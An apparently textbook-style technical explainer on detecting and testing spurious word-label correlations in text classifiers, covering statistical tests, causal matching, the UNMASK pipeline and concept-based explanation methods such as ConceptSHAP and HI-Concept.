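Associations between drinking and drug use, or between gender and disease, are probably common in general text, so a model can learn them before it sees any labelled examples. Prompting does not remove them. Fine-tuning can weaken them if the data contains enough counterexamples, and would presumably strengthen them if the data contains the same association. A model learns style shortcuts from the fine-tuning data, but it needs good pretraining to detect the style at all.

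Developers who fine-tune a model can count the training texts in which each suspect word appears without its usual label. But if they only prompt a model, they usually have no access to the pretraining text and have to test the model with edited inputs.

These experiments do not directly support Zhao and colleagues' expectation that confounding harms explanations more in pretrained models. They measure which features change a model's predictions, not how well an explanation identifies those features.

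## Finding suspect words and checking that the model relies on them

A developer who is looking for shortcuts usually starts with the training data and ends with the model:

1. Count how often each word appears with each label.
2. Test whether the association is stronger than chance would produce.
3. Repeat the test on examples held back from the first count.
4. Judge whether the word has any bearing on the label.
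5. Edit the word out of some texts, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model's predictions change.

### Counting words and testing the counts

The counts for one word fit in a table with two rows and two columns. For "trailer" in the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, they are:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| With "trailer" | 260 | 90 |
| Without "trailer" | 340 | 310 |

The odds of a positive review are 260/90, or 2.9, with the word and 340/310, or 1.1, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio measures only the strength of the association, so a table with a tenth as many reviews in every cell would have the same ratio.

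Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic, which also depends on how common the word is:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of texts with the word, p̂ is the share of those texts that have a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. In a balanced set of positive and negative reviews, p₀ is 0.5. A word that appears in 100 reviews, 65 of them positive, has z = 0.15/0.05 = 3.0. With the same 65% share in 1,000 reviews, z rises to 9.5. A high z can therefore come from a strong association, a common word, or both.

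*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) gives the counts for "nobody" in SNLI's training set: 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs. With three labels, p₀ is one third, so z is about 68. A weak association can also produce a high z if the word is common. A word in 40,000 pairs, 40% of them neutral, would have a z of 28. Gardner and colleagues found "for" and "to" at the top of the list for neutral pairs, and "there" at the top for entailment. Ranking by p̂ alone favors rare words. A word that occurs once always has a share of 100%, so analysts who rank this way need an arbitrary minimum count.

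Testing thousands of words produces false alarms. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and even if none of them were connected to the labels, a test at the 1% level would flag about 280. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Each word then needs a z of about 5. In a balanced set with two labels, this means that at least 75% of the texts containing a word must share a label if the word appears in 100 texts, 58% if it appears in 1,000 and 52.5% if it appears in 10,000. The word with 65 positive reviews out of 100 is no longer flagged, but the one with 650 out of 1,000 still is. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it only limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words, for instance to 5%.

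Words at the top of a long list are there partly by chance, so their associations tend to look weaker in new data. Repeating the test on held-out examples removes many of the words that ranked high by chance. It can't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset, so "trailer" would pass both times.

### Separating genuine words from spurious ones

None of these tests can distinguish a spurious word like "trailer" from an opinion word like "superb", and opinion words fill the top of the list. The order of the list is also unreliable. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a set of IMDb reviews in which "and" correlates more strongly with positive sentiment than "excellent" does.

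Somebody can read through the list and decide, at least if it is short. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, automate part of the work by training a second classifier that sorts words rather than texts. They start with the words that have the largest weights in a simple text classifier, roughly 270 to 370 per dataset. For each sentence s that contains such a word, they find the most similar sentence s* that doesn't contain it, comparing up to five words on either side of the gap. With labels coded as 1 and −1, the estimated effect of the word is

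τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

where the sum runs over the N sentences with the word. For example, one positive sentence calls it "refreshing" to see a certain kind of film, and its closest match has "rare" in the same place and is negative. This pair adds 2 to the sum. Another positive sentence mentions the direction of "spielberg", and its match, also positive, mentions the direction of "kevin". That pair adds nothing.

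Often no good match exists, which makes the estimated effect τ unreliable. In Wang and Culotta's opening example, several spurious and genuine words had similar effects, but the genuine ones had closer matches. So the word classifier also uses the similarity of the matches and the word's original weight. It is trained on words that people have labelled as spurious or genuine, between 113 and 264 per dataset.

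On film reviews, the word classifier had an AUC of 0.78, meaning it ranked a random spurious word as more suspect than a random genuine one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was 0.66 on Kindle book reviews, 0.82 on toxic Wikipedia comments and 0.69 on toxic tweets. When Wang and Culotta trained the word classifier on the other dataset for the same task, the AUCs were 0.74, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.74, in the same order. Labelled words from one dataset are therefore useful in another, but a person still has to check the results. Many errors involved words too rare to have good matches.

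Wang and Culotta then removed words from the text classifier, starting with the most suspect. Performance improved by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews on misaligned examples, in which the spurious word points to the wrong label. It fell by about 20 points on examples in which the word points to the right label. Because these latter examples were more common, performance on the combined test set gradually declined.

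### Problems with estimating a word's effect

Two reviews almost never share all their other words, so they can't be matched exactly. In *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*, Shan, Foulds and Pan (2020) leave out the word under study, compress the rest of each text into a short vector, and pair texts with similar vectors. They then apply McNemar's test, which checks whether the labels within the pairs differ more often in one direction than in the other.

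Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) show in *The Confounder Trap* why this precaution matters. If a review's vector encodes whether "trailer" appears, reviews that contain the word have no close matches among reviews that don't. A richer representation can make this worse because it is more likely to encode the word.

Neubrander and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Let e be the probability that a text contains the word, given the text's vector, and let R be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could detect the word from the vector. Then

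P(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R/α

for any α between 0 and ½. If a classifier can detect the word with 1% errors, at most 10% of the texts have an e between 0.1 and 0.9. The others have hardly any texts to compare them with.

They tested this on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, estimating the effect of using positive rather than negative opinion words. When a small version of BERT learned from the full text, typically only 2% to 6% of the reviews fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Hiding the opinion words during training raised this to between 87% and 98%. Some bias remained, at 0.10 in the hardest setting with a yes-or-no outcome, compared with 0.23 without any adjustment. Erasing everything that predicts the word would not solve the problem either, because it would also erase fame, which predicts "trailer" and which the analyst needs to adjust for. Wang and Culotta avoid the simplest form of the problem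 by removing the word before they compare contexts, although other words that usually accompany it could still reveal it.

Genuine words can also appear to have small effects. If a sentence calls a film "excellent and marvelous", replacing "excellent" leaves it positive. In Kindle reviews, Cheng and colleagues found that the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, and 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. A cutoff on the effect could therefore discard "excellent" as spurious.

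They suggest ranking words by the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which the earlier discussion of "Titanic" and "not" introduced. If a positive word never makes a text more negative, both can be calculated from ordinary predictions:

PN = 1 − P(Y = 1 | without the word) / P(Y = 1 | with the word)

PS = 1 − P(Y = 0 | with the word) / P(Y = 0 | without the word)

where Y = 1 means positive and both texts have the same context. Suppose a sentence full of praise is positive with probability 0.80 without "excellent" and 0.95 with it. The effect is only 0.15 and PN is 0.16, but PS is 0.75, because the word removes three quarters of the remaining chance of a negative label. The assumption fails in sentences with words like "not" and "hardly".

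In tests on Wang and Culotta's data, the new measures raised the share of removed words that were spurious from 32% to 46% for film reviews, and from 37% to 41% for Kindle reviews. The Kindle result is no better than chance, because people had labelled 119 of the 270 candidates (44%) as spurious. For now, when there are only a few hundred candidates, reading through them seems more reliable than either method.

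### Testing the model on unedited text

To test whether models pick up these word-label associations, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single words as input. On SNLI, the 50 words with the highest z for a label raised the model's probability of that label by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 words with the lowest z. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

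Serrano and colleagues use ordinary test examples instead. Among texts that contain a suspect word, they compare a model's accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with a different label. A model that relies on the word should do better on the first group. They then calculate the probability of a gap at least as large if the same number of correct answers fell at random among the texts. For RoBERTa-large models trained on SNLI or on pairs of possibly duplicate questions, this probability was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. For a third dataset, it was 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053 in three training runs.

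They also tried to even out the counts by reweighting the training examples, which made thousands of words less informative about the label. Models trained on the reweighted data still did better on texts with the usual labels. The reweighting had strengthened associations between two-word phrases and labels, and the models may have learned those instead. Balanced word counts therefore don't guarantee that the model is free of the bias.

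The comparison itself has a weakness. Texts with the unusual label may simply be harder, for example because an entailment that contains "nobody" requires more careful reading. An edit avoids this problem, since it compares a text with itself. If y is the label that the word usually accompanies, the quantity to measure is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

averaged over many texts. A clearly negative value means that the model relied on the word, provided that the edit changed nothing else that matters. Some features, such as word overlap, can't be swapped out like a name, so somebody has to rewrite the sentence.

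### UNMASK: automating the procedure

Ravuru and Srivastava use language models for both the search and the rewriting. Their pipeline, UNMASK, starts with 5,000 training examples without their labels. GPT-4o reads them in small batches and proposes patterns that recur but are not needed for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" and "didn't". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs it where necessary. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the repairs and the removal of near-duplicates.

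In the next stage, a program uses the labels in 70% of the examples to build a two-by-two table for every pattern and label. It then applies Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must pass again on the other 30%. The program ranks the remaining patterns by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and predictive accuracy, and keeps the top ten.

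Before collecting any edits, Ravuru and Srivastava screen the patterns on misaligned examples. For example, if negation usually goes with contradiction, they take pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and check whether the model labels them contradictions more often than it does pairs without a negation. All ten MNLI patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being given the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the edits lower the model's probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. A full run costs about $10 in language model fees.

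### What UNMASK found

The pipeline confirmed nine of the ten MNLI patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. It confirmed the same patterns in each of three training runs. The table shows seven of the patterns. Δp is the average change for BERT, in points.

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Δp | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
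| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
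| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "All", "every" or "always" in premise, "no", "none" or "never" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The strength of a correlation in the data was a poor guide to whether the models used it. Negation in the hypothesis had the lowest odds ratio of the ten patterns but affected both models, while three patterns with higher ratios affected only BERT. The clearest case is "there is" with "no", whose removal had a significant effect on BERT (p = 0.0025) and practically none on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

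The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as further evidence that correlation doesn't guarantee reliance, but the evidence is weak because only 27 edited pairs were available. The average change of −7.4 points is about the same as for negation, which passed with 421 pairs. They estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The odds ratio is also unreliable, because the published percentages imply that the pattern occurred in about six of the held-back examples, five of them contradictions.

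The top ten patterns in each of the sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, consisted almost entirely of opinion words such as "superb" and "worst". There were enough texts to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDb. The pipeline confirmed none of them, and the average change was less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since opinion words correlate with the label because they express it. The test can show only that no single group of words is indispensable, not that BERT ignores opinion words. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the edited text still contained plenty of evidence for the same label.

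CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which people have also marked mentions of eight demographic groups. The pipeline confirmed all ten of its patterns on both models. Six of the patterns contained group names, which together covered every marked group except "male" and "female". The largest effect, a drop of 67 points on BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words are hardly spurious in a test for toxicity, and Wang and Culotta list both as genuine. GPT-4o's judgement of what the task requires was evidently wrong here, so a person should still review the final list.

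### Using the patterns to repair the model

Each pattern is a piece of code, so a program can run it on the whole training set and group the examples by pattern and label. Methods that need such groups normally depend on people to mark them. Ravuru and Srivastava took equal numbers of examples from each group and tried several debiasing methods.

On HANS, the test of lexical overlap, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% but lowered its MNLI accuracy by about one point. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. On CivilComments, deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on balanced groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of demographic group and label that the model handles worst. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with the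 same method and hand-marked groups, so the automatic groups appear to be about as good.

Simpler searches did worse with this debiasing method. The ten single words most associated with a label produced a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% on BERT. All ten were insults, and none named a demographic group. Adding UNMASK's statistical tests to the single-word search raised the accuracy to 68.2%. But the ranking depends on the debiasing method. Another method trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the patterns. With that method, the single words reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's patterns.

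It is less clear whether checking the model's reliance improves the repair. With BERT, using only the nine CivilComments patterns that passed a stricter test gave 71.8%, compared with 70.7% for all ten, but results varied by two to three points between training runs. There was no consistent benefit with RoBERTa. The check seems most useful for deciding whether a repair is necessary. On IMDb, where no pattern passed, the same method changed accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.9%.

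### How the procedure can fail

An edit can change a text's meaning and so its correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label, including 45 of the 50 NLI pairs. In one kind of error, GPT-4o replaced "never" with "rarely". If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good model should lower its probability of contradiction. Suppose this happens in 10% of the pairs and the probability falls by 80 points each time. The average drop would be 8 points, as large as the measured effect of negation, even if the model didn't rely on negation. This is a worst case, because all five NLI failures were borderline. Still, it's worth reading a sample of the edits before trusting an effect of a few points.

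Edits also have side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, study reward models, which score chatbots' answers. They asked GPT-4o to change only one property of a text, such as its sentiment, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. If removing a cue lowered a score by 5 points and correcting typos raised it by 3, comparing the original and edited texts would show a drop of only 2.

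To correct for this, the researchers have the model rewrite the text twice, first removing the cue and then restoring it, and they compare the two rewritten versions. Neither contains typos, so the comparison gives the full 5 points. This works if side effects are equally likely when removing and restoring the cue, and if they add to the score without interacting with the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava compare each edit with the original, so their results include any side effects of rewriting.

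By default, UNMASK also removes all the confirmed patterns in a text together, so the same drop in probability can count as evidence for each of them. In one MNLI pair, a single edit removed "all" from the premise and "neither" and "no one" from the hypothesis, which eliminated four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe Δp as an upper limit on what a pattern contributes. When they removed one pattern at a time on CivilComments, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. They report no such test for MNLI, where three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap and six involve negation or contrasting absolutes. The nine confirmed patterns may amount to only three separate shortcuts: overlap, negation and length.

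Finally, the pipeline can't test a pattern unless it is proposed first. GPT-4o proposes only patterns it finds in small batches of text, and each must be written as a line of code. Word lists and length limits can be written this way, but the style and topic shortcuts that Zhou and colleagues planted in restaurant and beer reviews can't. Chew and colleagues suggest detecting suspect words with their spurious score, which requires no list of candidates but scores only one word at a time. A shortcut such as formal language or a general impression of the acting may not be identifiable by any single word or rule, so a developer has to look for it in the model's hidden representation.

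## Extracting concepts that change the prediction

A concept is a feature above the level of single words, such as acting or sports. Researchers usually represent a concept as a direction in the model's hidden representation. The further a text's vector extends in that direction, the higher the text scores for the concept. Finding directions that predict a model's output is fairly easy, but finding directions that affect it is harder, because the hidden representation also encodes features that the model ignores.

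Suppose the hidden representation of a sentiment classifier contains only two features. The first, z, is 1 if the review praises the acting and 0 if it doesn't. The second, e, is 1 if the review mentions a trailer. The classifier predicts a positive review whenever z is 1 and never reads e, but the two features are equal in 90% of a set of 1,000 reviews:

| | e = 1 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| z = 1 (predicted positive) | 450 | 50 |
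| z = 0 (predicted negative) | 50 | 450 |

A concept built on e matches the classifier's prediction in 900 reviews. But setting e to 0 in every hidden representation changes no predictions, while setting z to 0 changes 500. A method that selects concepts only by how well they predict the output would still rate mentions of trailers highly.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) produced the same situation in a real network trained to tell pictures of horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, since repainting a bar did not change the network's prediction. Yet TCAV, an established concept method, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. TCAV finds a direction that separates red pictures from green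 ones and checks whether a small step along it would raise the score for a class. Most red bars were horizontal, so that direction probably captured orientation as well as colour.

Goyal and colleagues propose measuring the causal concept effect instead:

CaCE = E[ f(x) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(C = 0) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and the two terms are its average values after adding the concept C to every input and after removing it. The result for colour was zero. A program can repaint a bar, but it can't easily remove the discussion of acting from a film review and leave the rest intact, so most concept methods for text intervene on the hidden representation.

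### The concept model in ConceptSHAP

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design that HI-Concept later extended. The design splits a trained network at one layer into a lower part, φ, which produces the hidden representation, and an upper part, ψ, which makes the prediction. It inserts a concept model between them, which reduces the representation to a few concept scores and rebuilds it from those scores with a small network, g. Only the concept directions and g change during training.

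They judge a set of concepts by its completeness:

η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

The three terms are the accuracy of predictions made through the concept scores, of random guesses and of the original model. Completeness is 1 if the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy and 0 if they do no better than guessing.

ConceptSHAP is, strictly, the score that divides this completeness among the concepts. Each concept gets its Shapley value, the amount it adds to the completeness, averaged over every order of adding the concepts. The two-feature classifier shows the weakness of this score. If the classifier labels every review correctly, z alone has a completeness of 1. With e alone, g can guess z correctly 90% of the time, so the completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The trailer feature e adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after z, so its importance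 is 0.4. The acting feature z adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after e, so its importance is 0.6. ConceptSHAP would therefore give trailers 40% of the credit for predictions that don't depend on them.

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a small network that classified IMDb reviews with 90% accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. To see whether the concepts affected predictions, they took the phrases closest to each concept and added five of them to the end of every test review. The average score without the added phrases was 0.516, where 1 means positive.

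| Frequent words in phrases near the concept | ConceptSHAP importance | Average score with the phrases added |
|---|---|---|
| "worst", "awful", "waste" | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| "not", "too", "even" | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| "like", "love", "character" | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| "excellent", "perfectly", "wonderful" | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four concepts moved the score in the expected direction, but their importance did not reliably predict the size of their effect. The second concept had the highest importance but less than half the effect of the first. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps to identify mildly negative reviews, which the first misses. A concept can therefore be valuable for reproducing a model's predictions without having the largest effect on them.

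### How HI-Concept is trained to find influential concepts

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, the published version of the HI-Concept preprint, keep this concept model and add an explicit reward for concepts that change the output. They normally cut the network at the penultimate layer and use ten concepts. An explanation takes four steps:

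1. The lower part of the network turns a text x into its hidden representation φ(x).
2. The concept model computes a score for each concept direction cᵢ. The score is pᵢ(x) = φ(x)·cᵢ, or zero if this falls below a threshold (0.1 for ten concepts).
3. The small network g rebuilds the hidden representation from the ten scores.
4. The upper part of the network makes a prediction from the rebuilt representation, ψ(g(p(x))).

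Training minimises the sum of four losses, each a number that is lower when the concept model does better in some respect. The reconstruction loss compares the predictions made from the original and the rebuilt representation:

L_rec = − Σ ψ_b(φ(x)) log ψ_b(g(p(x)))

where the sum runs over the labels b. It is lowest when the concept model gives each label the same probability as the original model. The loss says nothing about how the concept model gets there, so in the two-feature example a concept built on e would already do fairly well.

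The regularisation loss is meant to keep the concepts understandable:

L_reg = − λ₁ × (average of cᵢ·φ(x) over the texts nearest to each concept) + λ₂ × (average of cᵢ·cⱼ over all pairs of concepts)

The first term draws each concept towards a group of real texts, and the second pushes the concepts apart so that they don't all describe the same thing. ConceptSHAP uses both losses in much the same form.

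Zhao and colleagues add two more. The auto-encoding loss compares the representations themselves:

L_enc = (1/d) ‖ φ(x) − g(p(x)) ‖²

where d is the length of the vector. Without it, g could produce any vector that happens to give the right prediction, and removing a concept from such a vector would have no clear meaning. Finally, the causality loss rewards large effects:

L_cau = − Σ Σ | ψ(g(p(x) with pᵢ = 0)) − ψ(g(p(x))) |

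The sums run over a random selection of concepts and over the training texts. For each text, the concept model makes one prediction with all the scores and another with a concept's score set to zero. The minus sign means that a bigger difference gives a lower loss. The total is

L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑ L_enc + λ_c L_cau

with λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 0.5 and λₑ = 1. The weight of the causality loss, λ_c, was 1 in most experiments and 3 for BERT on IMDb.

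The causality loss conflicts with the reconstruction loss, so the researchers add the causality loss only after 50 of the 100 passes through the data. From then on, they freeze g and adjust only the concept directions. They exempt the last concept from the causality loss so that it can hold whatever context the rebuilt representation needs, and they leave it out of the explanations. After training, they discard any concept whose removal has almost no effect.

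That final filter is useful when a user has asked for too many concepts. However, it raises the average over the concepts that remain, even if none of them has improved. It can also remove rare shortcuts. The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in GPT-2's training data appeared in 0.3% of the reviews and still misled the model badly. On similar reviews, removing a concept for such a name could change at most 0.3% of the predictions, so HI-Concept would probably discard it.

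### Measuring effects inside the concept model

Zhao and colleagues report three main measures. Recovering accuracy is the share of test texts for which the concept model and the original model predict the same label. CaCE, as they compute it, is the average absolute change in the output when a concept's score is zero:

CaCE(cᵢ) = average of | ψ(g(p(x))) − ψ(g(p(x) without cᵢ)) |

The accuracy change applies the same removal to recovering accuracy. With n concepts, it is

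ΔAcc = (1/n) Σ | Acc(all concepts) − Acc(all concepts except cᵢ) |

This CaCE differs from the one that Goyal and colleagues defined. Theirs keeps the sign of the effect, so if a concept raises the probability of a label by 10 points in half of the texts and lowers it by 10 in the others, its CaCE is zero. The absolute version gives 0.10. It therefore detects concepts whose effect depends on context, but it also counts random disturbances as effects. (An appendix to the HI-Concept paper gives a formula without the absolute value, though the main text has it.)

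The more serious difference is where the intervention takes place. Goyal and colleagues change the input and run the original classifier. HI-Concept removes a score from the concept model and then rebuilds the representation, so the result depends on what g has learned. In the two-feature example, a concept model that has only the score for e must guess z from it, and g will set both features to the value of e. Removing e then also removes the guess about z:

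| Concepts in the concept model | Recovering accuracy | ΔAcc | Predictions of the original classifier that change when e is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| z only | 100% | 50 points | – |
| e only | 90% | 40 points | 0% |
| z and e | 100% | 25 points | 0% |

A concept that the classifier never uses thus reaches a recovering accuracy of 90% and a ΔAcc of 40 points. The auto-encoding loss doesn't help if the explanation can include only one concept, because e predicts z as well as z predicts e. It does help if the explanation can include both, since g can then rebuild each feature from its own score and removing e has no effect. But that correct explanation has a lower ΔAcc than the wrong one, because ΔAcc is averaged over all the concepts. ΔAcc is therefore only comparable between concept sets of the same size, and even then a large value doesn't prove that the original model uses the concept.

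Zhao and colleagues also test concepts by insertion. They start with the most important concept, add the others one by one, and expect recovering accuracy to rise gradually. On AG-News, a set of articles about world news, sports, business and technology, the T5 model's recovering accuracy was zero with up to five concepts, 50% with six and 99% with seven. Accuracy can fall far below the level of guessing among the four topics because T5 can output any word, and the researchers count all words other than the topic names as a separate answer. A representation rebuilt from too few concepts may be unlike anything T5 normally produces. In that case, removing a concept would damage the prediction without showing that T5 relies on that concept to choose a topic.

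Intervening on the original representation would be a better test. For example, one could subtract the direction cᵢ from φ(x) and pass the result straight to ψ. This avoids g, but the altered vector might still be unusual. Editing the text avoids both problems but has side effects.

### What the causality loss contributes

An ablation study removes one part of a method at a time to see what each contributes. Zhao and colleagues did this for BERT. They label the results table IMDb in its caption but AG-News in the text, and the figures match their main results for AG-News.

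| | Recovering accuracy | CaCE | ΔAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54% |
| Without causality loss | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95% |
| Without auto-encoding loss | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11% |
| Without regularisation loss | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23% |
| Without reconstruction loss | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41% |

The causality loss doubled CaCE and more than tripled ΔAcc, with practically no drop in recovering accuracy. Removing the reconstruction loss (last row) gave the highest ΔAcc, but the concept model then disagreed with BERT on about a third of the articles, so its concepts explained a different set of predictions from BERT's. All the experiments used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

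The causality loss is almost the same quantity as CaCE, and close to ΔAcc. If a concept model is trained to make removals matter, finding that they do confirms that the optimisation worked, but is weak evidence that the explanation is right. Optimising for an effect is still reasonable if the user wants to know about effects, but the evidence for the result has to come from a different measure.

HI-Concept's improvement also looks smaller for the most influential concept than it does on average. On AG-News with BERT, HI-Concept's top concept had a CaCE of 0.130 and ConceptSHAP's had 0.134, so HI-Concept's average advantage must come from its other concepts. A user who looks only at the top concept might gain little in causal effect from HI-Concept, though Zhao and colleagues argue that its top concept is easier to understand. Its keywords include "bush", "eu" and "china" and clearly point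 to world politics, while ConceptSHAP's top concept mixes "apple" and "Microsoft" with "red" and "game".

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, provide an outside comparison of several methods on seven language models and four datasets, with 20 concepts each. They measure a concept's effect only on texts in which it is active, so rare concepts aren't at a disadvantage. For example, a concept that occurs in 2% of texts and decides the prediction in all of them has an effect of 2% by the usual average and 100% by theirs. They also measure how similar texts with the same concept are, using a separate model that compares sentences. A similarity of zero means the texts have no more in common than random pairs from the dataset. The table gives averages over the seven models.

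| Method | Recovering accuracy | Predictions changed by removing a concept | Similarity of texts with the concept | Texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

HI-Concept had the largest effects and the least coherent concepts of the four methods. Le Bail and colleagues say the large effects were to be expected because the training objective includes a stand-in for the effect measure, and they attribute the loss of coherence to the same objective. An average HI-Concept concept was active in half of all texts, which makes it hard to name. A developer looking for a shortcut needs a name to know which texts to collect or edit.

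The other two methods in the table use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds the hidden representation from concept scores, but it has many more concepts and allows only a few (ten in this comparison) to be active in any one text. ClassifSAE, which Le Bail and colleagues developed, adds a small classifier that has to reproduce the model's labels from a subset of the concepts. It also penalises concepts that are active in more than 10% of texts. To explain an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AG-News, ClassifSAE took 14 minutes to train, while HI-Concept, which has to run the upper layers of the language model repeatedly, took 84 minutes.

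These concepts can also be a starting point for studying errors. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for examining how the features found by a sparse autoencoder relate to a classifier's predictions and mistakes. A feature that is common among the mistakes is a good candidate for a shortcut, but this is again a correlation, so the developer still has to test the feature's effect.

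### What people learn from the explanations

Zhao and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They showed volunteers 100 AG-News articles and asked them to guess the topic the model had chosen, first without help and then with an explanation. The explanations included highlighted words and keywords for the relevant concepts, which GPT-3.5 summarised in a short label. The researchers compared these with explanations from Polyjuice, which generates edited versions of a text to find which words matter.

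| | No explanation | ConceptSHAP | Polyjuice | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 72.5% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Seconds per article | 10.7 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 |

This is better evidence than CaCE or ΔAcc, because the causality loss doesn't directly optimise people's guesses. But the study was small, with four PhD students in AI-related fields and, judging by the percentages, 200 answers per condition. The eight-point gain over no explanation would then be 16 answers, which is not far beyond what chance could produce. The volunteers also saw the same articles first without help, then with ConceptSHAP and then with HI-Concept, so they may have improved with practice. Practice can't be the only factor, though, since they did worse in the second round than in the first.

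The gain may also arise because HI-Concept's concepts at the penultimate layer largely coincide with the topics, such as sports, technology and politics. A label such as "sports" next to an article reveals the model's answer without explaining how the model reached it. Concepts from BERT's ninth layer, including one about China and another consisting mostly of adjectives, were less closely tied to the answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend the penultimate layer because its concepts are more coherent, but an earlier layer may be more useful for finding shortcuts because a feature such as style hasn't yet merged with the prediction.

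The 2023 preprint reports a different study, in which four people picked the words they thought had caused each prediction. Zhao and colleagues then calculated how much weight each method gave to those words, and found an average of 0.83 for HI-Concept and 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. That result supports HI-Concept only if the classifier uses the same evidence as people. If a classifier relied on a shortcut, a correct explanation would highlight words that most people would not choose, and would score badly in this test.

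Even a correct explanation does not show whether the model should use a concept. One AG-News article, about a basketball game between the United States and Spain, has the label "world", but BERT classified it as sports. HI-Concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, while ConceptSHAP highlighted "leads", "as expected" and "on thursday". HI-Concept's explanation of BERT's prediction is more plausible, but it hardly reveals a fault in BERT, since an article about basketball arguably belongs under sports rather than "world".

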